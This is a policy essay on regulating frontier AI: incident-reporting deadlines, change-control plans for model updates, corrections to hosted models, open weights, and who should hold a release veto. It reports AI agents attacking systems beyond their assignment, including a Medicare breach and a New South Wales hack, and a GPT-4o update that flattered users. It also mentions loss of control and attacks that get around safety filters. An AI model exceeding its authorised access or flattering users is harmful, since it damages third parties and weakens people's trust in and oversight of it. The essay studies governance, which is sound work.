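No Australian law required OpenAI to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia does have a 72-hour deadline for reporting ransomware payments, as Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* describes, but nobody had paid a ransom. If one counts from August 12, the other rules give these dates:

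| Rule | Did it cover the breach? | When a report would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Arguably | August 17, to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | August 27, if it had |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably wouldn't have covered it | August 15, if it had |

OpenAI may have learned of the breach a few days before August 12, in which case each date would be earlier.

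The EU's Code is the only rule that might plausibly apply to the Medicare breach, but it covers only "serious" breaches, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The model also has to fall under the Act, which mainly covers models on the EU market, and this one was unreleased. For the Hugging Face attack, LawAI could point to the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, but in June that model wasn't on the market either. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

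Even if the developer had reported to the AI Office on time, the report would have gone to Brussels, while the people who could fix the vulnerability were in Australia. A good reporting rule therefore has to require developers to send what they know to both the victim and the regulator within a few days.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it now thinks informing people with partial information is better. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. They handled it much as a security researcher would report a flaw in somebody else's software. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers such flaws, doesn't commit to a strict timeline for publication. That approach is reasonable for someone who finds a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited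 one. When another agent hacked a New South Wales government system around the start of October, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours.

The Australian government announced on November 10 that it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, and another is to explore protections for those who report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. It hasn't said how many days companies would have to report, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI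 is unlikely to face any penalty for the June breach. Police hadn't investigated it because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### When an update makes a new model

A company can change a model considerably without changing the model's name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. The results of the company's usual tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

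The law is of limited help in deciding which changes matter. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" but doesn't define the term. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May is more practical. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

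It is more useful to ask whether a change has made the evidence behind the last approval outdated than whether the model is "new." The answer differs among four common changes to Heron.

Loosening a safety filter doesn't change Heron's abilities, so the old evidence about them still holds, but the old evidence about its safeguards doesn't. If the filter now lets through 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent, twice as many succeed, but a small test could easily miss the change. In a test with 500 attacks, the old filter would let through five on average, and the new one would let through five or fewer about one time in 15.

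Further training can change both what Heron can do and what it refuses to do, even if the company only wanted it to write better emails, so new evidence is needed on both.

New tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. A version of Heron that could only describe an attack becomes far more dangerous if it can run programs on the internet, because it may then be able to carry out the attack.

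A longer run time is the easiest change to overlook, because it may only require raising a limit in a settings file. But AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the largest token budget AISI tried. If the company tested Heron in one-hour runs, it knows little about what Heron can do in a week-long run.

The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices suggest a workable rule. The release committee, or a regulator if there is one, approves a plan together with the model, and the plan sorts later changes in advance:

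| Change | Goes ahead once it passes the tests in the plan | Needs a new assessment and decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | A stricter or retrained filter | Removing a filter, or accepting more successful attacks |
| Further training | Training for ordinary tasks, if all scores stay within set limits | Training in a dangerous skill, or any score beyond its limit |
| New tools | Tools named in the plan that only read information | Tools that run code, spend money or change other systems |
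| Run time | Anything up to the longest time tested | Anything longer |

The old version stays in service until the new one has passed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes a similar "deployment card" that would state the conditions under which a developer may legally offer a model. If the card listed Heron's tools and maximum run time, a developer that exceeded them would clearly be outside its approval.

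The company should also compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment, not just with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise small changes can add up, as they can with devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices. Suppose the plan allows any update that raises Heron's success rate on the mock network by less than five percentage points. Six updates of four points each would raise it from 35 to 59 percent without triggering a review. Twenty attempts are also too few to measure such small changes. The company would need about 1,500 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of telling 35 percent from 40 percent. Repeating the full assessment at fixed intervals, say every six months, takes fewer resources and should happen whatever the small tests show.

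The plan also needs a trigger for outside events, such as someone else releasing software that lets Heron work for days. The remaining weakness is that the developer sorts its own changes into the two columns. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a record of every change and checking a random sample.

### Correcting a hosted model

A developer can change a hosted model for all its users within hours, which no drugmaker can do with pills already in people's homes. The developer has four main options.

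| Correction | Works best against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New or stricter filters | A known kind of misuse | They block harmless requests, and attackers look for ways around them |
| Narrower access | Harm that depends on who the user is | It doesn't help when the model misbehaves for honest users |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A fault that a recent update introduced | Old faults come back, and it's useless if the fault was always there |
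| Suspension | A serious fault that nobody understands yet | Everyone loses the service, including those who use it for defense |

Combining these measures often makes sense. If Heron starts attacking systems outside its assignment, its maker could suspend the agent functions the same day, leave the ordinary chatbot running, and restore the agents for a few monitored customers once it has found the cause. A rollback would be quicker, but only if the company knew the previous version didn't have the fault and had kept it ready to run.

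Suspending a model disrupts customers more as they come to depend on it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers lost access for 19 days. A hospital that uses Heron to sort urgent messages needs a fallback, and a developer will hesitate to suspend the model if it knows its customers have none. The developer should require customers in critical services to have a fallback before they start using the model.

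The developer can take all these steps on its own authority. A regulator that can order them, such as the Commission, depends heavily on the developer's data to choose the right one. If the regulator doesn't know whether a fault lies in the filter, the tools or the model, it can only do too little or shut everything down.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Almost none of this oversight works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can remove its filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the old one, but it can't force people who have a copy to switch. An order to withdraw the model would stop law-abiding companies from offering it but would hardly affect a criminal who already had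 it.

This makes an early mistake much more harmful. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Heron has a dangerous flaw that its maker's tests missed, and that the flaw would do the same harm every day until somebody dealt with it. If Heron is a hosted model and its maker needs 20 days to find and fix the flaw, the expected harm equals one day of damage (0.05 × 20). If people keep using published copies for two years, it equals about 36 days of damage. Publishing would have the same expected harm as hosting only if the chance of a missed flaw were about 1 in 730 instead of 1 in 20. Real harm wouldn't be this steady, since potential victims can improve their defenses, but the difference would still be large.

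Since filters and account checks won't help, a developer that wants to publish weights has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, even after a skilled person has tried to train it in. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that the model still fell short of OpenAI's High threshold. Such a test needs a wide margin, and far more than twenty failed attempts, because the tools that people connect to the model will keep improving for years.

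Publishing weights also has benefits that hosting lacks. Independent researchers can examine the model without asking permission, hospitals can keep their data on their own machines, and no company or government can switch the model off for everyone. Publishing adds little danger if equally capable weights are already available. A developer that wants these benefits can first offer the model as a hosted service, perhaps for six months, and publish the weights only if monitoring finds no serious problems. The developer would then find many of the faults while it could still correct them, but an attacker who expected the weights to be published could wait for them.

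## Who should have the power to refuse a release

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal framework for frontier AI in June 2026, eight days apart. OpenAI's would have a government center test new frontier models before release but give it no power to stop them, while Anthropic's would let the government block a release. No US law yet makes a public body responsible for approving models, so officials resorted to export controls to hold back Fable 5.

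### Four premises

The case for government approval rests on four premises:

1. Some of the harms a frontier model could cause are severe and hard to reverse.
2. Developers don't bear the full cost of those harms.
3. Tests can tell safer releases from more dangerous ones.
4. A public body can judge the evidence well enough to improve on the developer's own decision.

The first two premises alone would justify making developers pay for the harm they cause, but justifying a veto also requires the other two.

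Critics of the first premise can point out that nothing so severe has happened: the incidents that leading developers have disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But models are improving quickly, so a clean record with weaker models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Waiting for a disaster can also be deadly. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The drug killed more than 100 people, and Congress required evidence of safety the next year.

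The first premise is strongest for published weights, which nobody can recall. For a hosted model, a power to order withdrawal might achieve much of what prior approval would, though it wouldn't undo an attack that the model had already helped with.

The usual objection to the second premise is that courts already make negligent companies pay. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with a new law, but he argues that liability alone isn't enough. He seems right about the worst cases. If attackers used a model to cause $3 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a third of it, and the victims would first have to prove which model the attackers had used. Courts may handle smaller harms well enough, which is a reason to limit the approval requirement to catastrophic risks.

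Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, reject the third premise. They argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine a model's potential dangers, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). This objection is serious, since Apollo learned very little about Astra's behavior from three days of testing. But it applies equally to the companies' own decisions, which rely on much the same tests. Anyone who thinks the tests are worthless should probably want to halt development, as Westover and Sheffield do, rather than leave the decision to the developer. An unreliable test can also be useful, depending on how much harm is at stake.

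Amodei himself raised the main objection to the fourth premise in the June essay that Anthropic released with its proposal. The objection is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks these were good reasons to require only transparency in 2023 and 2024, but he believes the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

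That reply is only partly convincing. An official who knows that cyberattacks are a real risk still doesn't know whether seven successes out of twenty are too many. A stronger point is that the developer would otherwise decide, and it has better information but also a reason to interpret it favorably. An agency could also concentrate on a few important models a year, since *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. The fourth premise is still the most doubtful, given how few staff the European Commission has for evaluations and how often the US testing center has changed leaders.

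### Where the FDA model fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but "Heron" could mean the weights, the weights with their filters, or an agent that a customer has built from Heron and three other programs. An agency that approved only the weights would miss dangers that come from an agent's tools, while one that required approval for every combination would receive thousands of applications.

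Carpenter and Ezell also stress deep uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or put probabilities on them. A drug reviewer doesn't know whether a new pill will damage the liver, but knows to check and can estimate the risk from a trial. Before the Hugging Face attack, only an unusually imaginative AI reviewer would have asked for a test of anything like it.

An AI model can harm people who never used it, whereas a drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, who has usually accepted some risk in the hope of getting better. For example, Heron could help somebody attack a hospital that has never used Heron. Comparing Heron's customers with other people, as a drug trial would, could miss that harm entirely. Responsibility for an AI model may also be split among a company that trains it, another that retrains it and a third that connects it to a payment system, while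 a drug has a single sponsor that the FDA can hold to account.

Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to experiment and to learn from other kinds of AI rules, and they expect better evaluation methods to solve some of the problems with approval regulation. This approach could preserve the core of approval regulation, a public decision that depends on experiments the developer has to perform, but it would drop the assumption that the agency knows in advance which product it is judging and what to look for.

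### The two gates in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. Any AI model whose planned training exceeded a high computing threshold would have to pass two gates.

Before training a model, a developer would need a Training Authorization. To get one, the developer would describe the model, give a training schedule, estimate how the model's capabilities will develop, and have its security and safety measures verified. Without this first check, someone could steal a dangerous model before any official had looked at it, or the developer could use the model internally without ever applying to release it.

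The regulator would monitor training. Suppose Heron's maker had forecast that, halfway through training, Heron would succeed in 10 percent of attacks on the mock network, but it succeeds in 35 percent. The regulator would learn that the company can't predict its own model, which may be a better reason to pause than the high success rate itself.

Meanwhile, the two sides would prepare for the second gate. The regulator would write the Certification Basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet before deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue the deployment card, which sets the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

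The card partly defines the product, and the early gate helps with risks that arise before release, but deep uncertainty remains. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges. Two are writing a comprehensive list of requirements and devising reliable experiments for them. The other three are developers who deploy models without permission, a computing threshold that may not separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and the burden on American innovation.

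As evidence that certification works, the proposal noted that American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. A collision near Washington has since killed 67 people, in January 2025. That count also excluded the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Flying is still remarkably safe, and the FAA deserves some of the credit. But despite decades of experience, it approved an aircraft whose maker had not properly explained a dangerous system, so an AI regulator shouldn't expect two gates to make up for poor information.

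### What the companies proposed in 2026

The proposals differ most on whether the government can stop a release, and Anthropic's own position changed considerably between June and November.

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The government's testing center, CAISI; private auditors check compliance every year | A government agency or licensed private bodies | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies, licensed private bodies or both |
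| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophe | Only with a judge's approval, for an imminent risk | Yes, for an unacceptable risk |
| Can it stop training or internal use? | No such power | The power concerns deployment | Agencies other than Commerce expressly can't | Yes |
| State laws | Federal law replaces them for the same frontier risks | Federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strong | Federal law replaces some of them | Mostly stay free to go further |

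Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before its release, but if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

American drug law once had a similar default. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market from 1960 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and in 1962 Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval. OpenAI's version gives reviewers less power than the 1938 law did, because they couldn't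 refuse a release even if they finished on time and found something alarming.

Khan worries most that the state laws could be gone for some years before the federal rules work. Congress could replace the state laws immediately, but agreed ways to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself don't exist yet, and the blueprint never defines "severe risk." OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing methods with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint keeps developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, but leaves the details to Congress. OpenAI's leaders have since asked for more, proposing in November that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

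Anthropic's June framework would let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The government's power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Amodei compared this power to the FAA's power over aircraft and wanted the government to be able to reverse a release as well as prevent one.

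The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much narrower. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying a Politico report, says the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. Companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings.

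The government probably could not have used such a law against Astra. AISI's results were worrying, but a judge might well have found no imminent danger to 50 people. The draft would also have required a court's permission for another suspension like Fable 5's, which would have suited Anthropic.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI initially called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than a competing House bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Others were more critical, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. By the end of November, Bullock was much more critical too. He praised Amodei's new essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what the essay recommends.

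The five elements of that essay go well beyond the October draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
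- Government agencies or licensed organizations test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training or use.
- Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
- The government can block training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits and the safeguards haven't kept up.

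The fourth element includes a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait doesn't apply to release, so the company could sell the model to the public on the first day. Regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and expects people to use the time for more safety testing.

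Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers these waits too short, and some arithmetic supports him. If training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a 60-day wait would hardly have slowed its releases. It would still prevent a runaway process in which generations follow each other within days. To slow development further, regulators would need the fifth element, and it isn't clear yet who would set its limits or how strict they would be.

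thezvi has a similar doubt about the first two elements. The big developers already test their models, and a company that wanted to satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously could probably do so. The power to block is what would make the tests matter.

### Commercial interests and the bills in Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from some of their own proposals. The federal law OpenAI proposes would replace state laws, so the company wouldn't have to deal with several regulators, and the federal evaluator couldn't refuse a launch. Amodei wants stricter controls on exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

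Approval rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors even if nobody intends that. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue, and one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" for startups that are about to reach the frontier. A fee that rises with revenue would help, as would public funding for the tests.

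These interests are a reason to check each provision carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Keeping full liability and giving the government a veto over training runs are both against Anthropic's interest. It would be more informative to see which provisions the companies' lobbyists defend once they are in a bill.

By early December 2026, Congress had several bills and drafts to choose from, and none of them appears to have passed:

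- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft from June, would require audits of frontier developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in the summer, is the bill that Bullock considers stronger than Anthropic's draft.
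- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

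Democrats take control of both houses in January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful and told Stanton that some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

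### Delay, capture and political abuse

The Cato Institute has long favored letting companies innovate without asking permission. The Center for Data Innovation, also a think tank, argued in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) that governments should regulate sectors rather than technologies, and performance rather than process. On that view, health regulators would oversee AI in hospitals, bank supervisors would oversee AI in banks, and nobody would need to approve Heron as a whole. An agency that blocked Heron because of its hacking abilities would also keep it from people who want help with their taxes.

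This argument is good for most uses of AI, but it works less well when the person misusing the model isn't in a regulated sector. A health regulator can tell a hospital which software to buy, but it has no authority over a teenager in another country who uses Heron to attack the hospital.

Delay also matters more because the developers who need approval have competitors abroad, and Trump has cited the fear that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei replies that export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centers and better protection of model weights would preserve enough of the US lead to allow some caution. Still, a US agency couldn't refuse the release of a foreign developer's weights.

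Capture is a slower danger. An agency that depends on five companies for access, methods and future jobs may come to see their convenience as the public interest. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. She therefore wants binding rules to go through the normal procedure for federal regulations, with public comment and a reasoned explanation for each change. That procedure often takes a year or more, and models change faster. One compromise is to set the acceptable level of risk by regulation and let the agency update its tests more quickly.

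A government could also use a veto to punish its enemies or reward its friends. Cato's Juan Londoño had this worry about Trump's June order, and the Fable 5 suspension did not ease it. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Limiting the veto to a few named risks would help too. But an official who dislikes a company could do nearly as much damage by asking for one more test every month as by refusing its model, so the law also needs a deadline for the decision.

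### When a delay is worth it

A delay is justified when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it postpones. All the following numbers are invented.

Suppose Heron would bring the public $5 million of benefits a day, and has a 5 percent chance of having a dangerous flaw its maker has missed. If Heron went on sale with the flaw, it would cause $20 billion of harm. The expected harm of selling it without a review is 0.05 × $20 billion, or $1 billion.

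An agency reviews Heron for 60 days, which postpones $300 million of benefits. If Heron fails the test, the agency holds it for another 120 days while the company looks for the flaw and fixes it if there is one. This postpones another $600 million. Let s be the chance that the test catches a real flaw and f the chance that it fails a sound model. In millions of dollars:

- expected harm prevented = 1,000 × s
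- expected benefits postponed = 300 + 600 × (0.05 × s + 0.95 × f)

| Test | Catches a real flaw | Fails a sound model | Harm prevented | Benefits postponed | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 10% | $800 million | $381 million | +$419 million |
| Mediocre | 50% | 20% | $500 million | $429 million | +$71 million |
| Poor | 30% | 30% | $300 million | $480 million | −$180 million |

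A test that fails flawed and sound models equally often provides no information about which models are flawed. A review based on it would be a waste, even though it would stop some dangerous models by chance.

The mediocre test is barely worth the delay, and it would make the agency look bad. About 21.5 percent of models would fail it, but only 2.5 percent would both fail it and have a flaw, so roughly seven out of eight refusals would block sound models. Each refusal would still be justified by the evidence, because a model that failed would have a 12 percent chance of a flaw, or about $2.3 billion of expected harm, while the extra wait would cost $600 million. But companies could point to many harmless products that the agency had delayed, and nobody could identify the disasters it had prevented. This pressure may lead the agency to start approving too much.

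Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the likelihood and size of the harm as well as the accuracy of the test. If the chance of a flaw were 1 percent instead of 5, the expected harm would be $200 million, and even a perfect test wouldn't justify a 60-day review. If the harm were $100 billion, even the mediocre test would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, which would easily justify the review. Much of the disagreement between Cato and the supporters of approval probably comes from different estimates of how likely and how large a catastrophe would be, and better evaluations would settle only part of it.

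The value of a veto also depends on competitors. If half of the harm would happen anyway because attackers could use another developer's model, the mediocre test would prevent only $250 million of harm while still postponing $429 million of benefits. This is the best argument for applying a veto to all frontier developers or to none.

A government can also make the delay cheaper. If the agency tested Heron during training, as in *Certified Safe*, the review after training might take 20 days and postpone $100 million instead of $300 million. If the tests were equally good, every net result in the table would improve by $200 million, though the agency would still learn nothing from the poor test. Letting vetted customers use Heron during the review would reduce the cost further, at some risk.

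### Four possible holders of the veto

| | Company board | Independent agency | Licensed private body | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Best access to staff and data, but directors depend on managers | Sees evidence from every company, but struggles to hire | Can pay competitive salaries | Has classified intelligence, but few specialists of its own |
| Independence | Weak | Strong from companies, less certain from the president | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Strong from companies on paper, but politically motivated |
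| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Days or weeks | Hours |
| Accountability | To shareholders or trustees | To Congress, the courts and the public | To the agency that licenses it | To voters, if they hear of the decision |
| Appeal | None for the public | To a court | To the licensing agency | Slow and uncertain |

A company board should keep the right to refuse a release, because nobody benefits from forcing a company to release a model it considers dangerous. But the board should not be the only body with that right, because its members owe their duties mainly to the company and usually learn about a model from the executives who want to launch it.

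The White House can act within hours and knows things about foreign attackers that nobody else does, which is useful in an emergency. For routine approvals, it is probably the worst of the four, because a president has friends and enemies among the companies, the staff changes with every election, and the White House can cite national security to avoid explaining its decisions.

Licensed private bodies are attractive because they can hire people whom a government can't afford. Amodei's June essay mentions a version called "regulatory markets," in which the government authorizes and inspects private organizations that evaluate models against government standards. Europe's notified bodies show the danger of letting manufacturers choose their own evaluators. Most of that danger would disappear if the agency assigned the evaluators, but a private body with perhaps a few dozen employees and limited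 insurance would still have to refuse permission to some of the richest companies in the world. Such a body seems better suited to testing models than to making the final decision.

The agency seems best placed to hold the final veto. It can compare evidence from all the companies, it would normally have to give reasons, and a court could review those reasons. But its independence from the president is uncertain. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove leaders of several supposedly independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. A law could at least require the agency to publish its reasons and the evaluators' recommendations, which would make political interference easier to see.

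Giving everyone a veto would be a mistake. If three bodies each refused 20 percent of sound models, and their errors were independent, only 51 percent of sound models would get through all three. Dangerous models would get through less often too, but it is cheaper to let several bodies advise and one decide. A reasonable division might look like this:

- The company's board can refuse a release at any time, but it can't overrule the agency.
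- An evaluator assigned by the agency tests the model and publishes a recommendation.
- The agency approves or refuses within 45 days, on published criteria and with published reasons.
- The White House can order an emergency stop for 14 days, which ends automatically unless the agency extends it.
- A court with technical advisers hears appeals within 30 days.

Suppose the evaluator finds that Heron succeeded eleven times out of twenty, and the agency still hasn't decided after 45 days. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company could launch Heron. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, an understaffed agency could block Heron indefinitely. A sensible middle course is to let the company release Heron to a limited group of vetted customers until the agency decides. The company would earn some money, and the agency would have less reason to stall.

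Suppose Heron is on sale and an official hears that somebody has found a way around its filters. The White House suspends Heron that evening. Over the next week, the evaluator finds that the method works only for hacking requests, so the agency lets Heron return with those functions switched off. Under Anthropic's October draft, before suspending Heron, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that more than 50 people or $1 billion were in imminent danger, using evidence that nobody had had time to examine. Judicial review is a valuable protection against abuse, but in an emergency it makes more sense for the judge to review a short suspension after it has begun.
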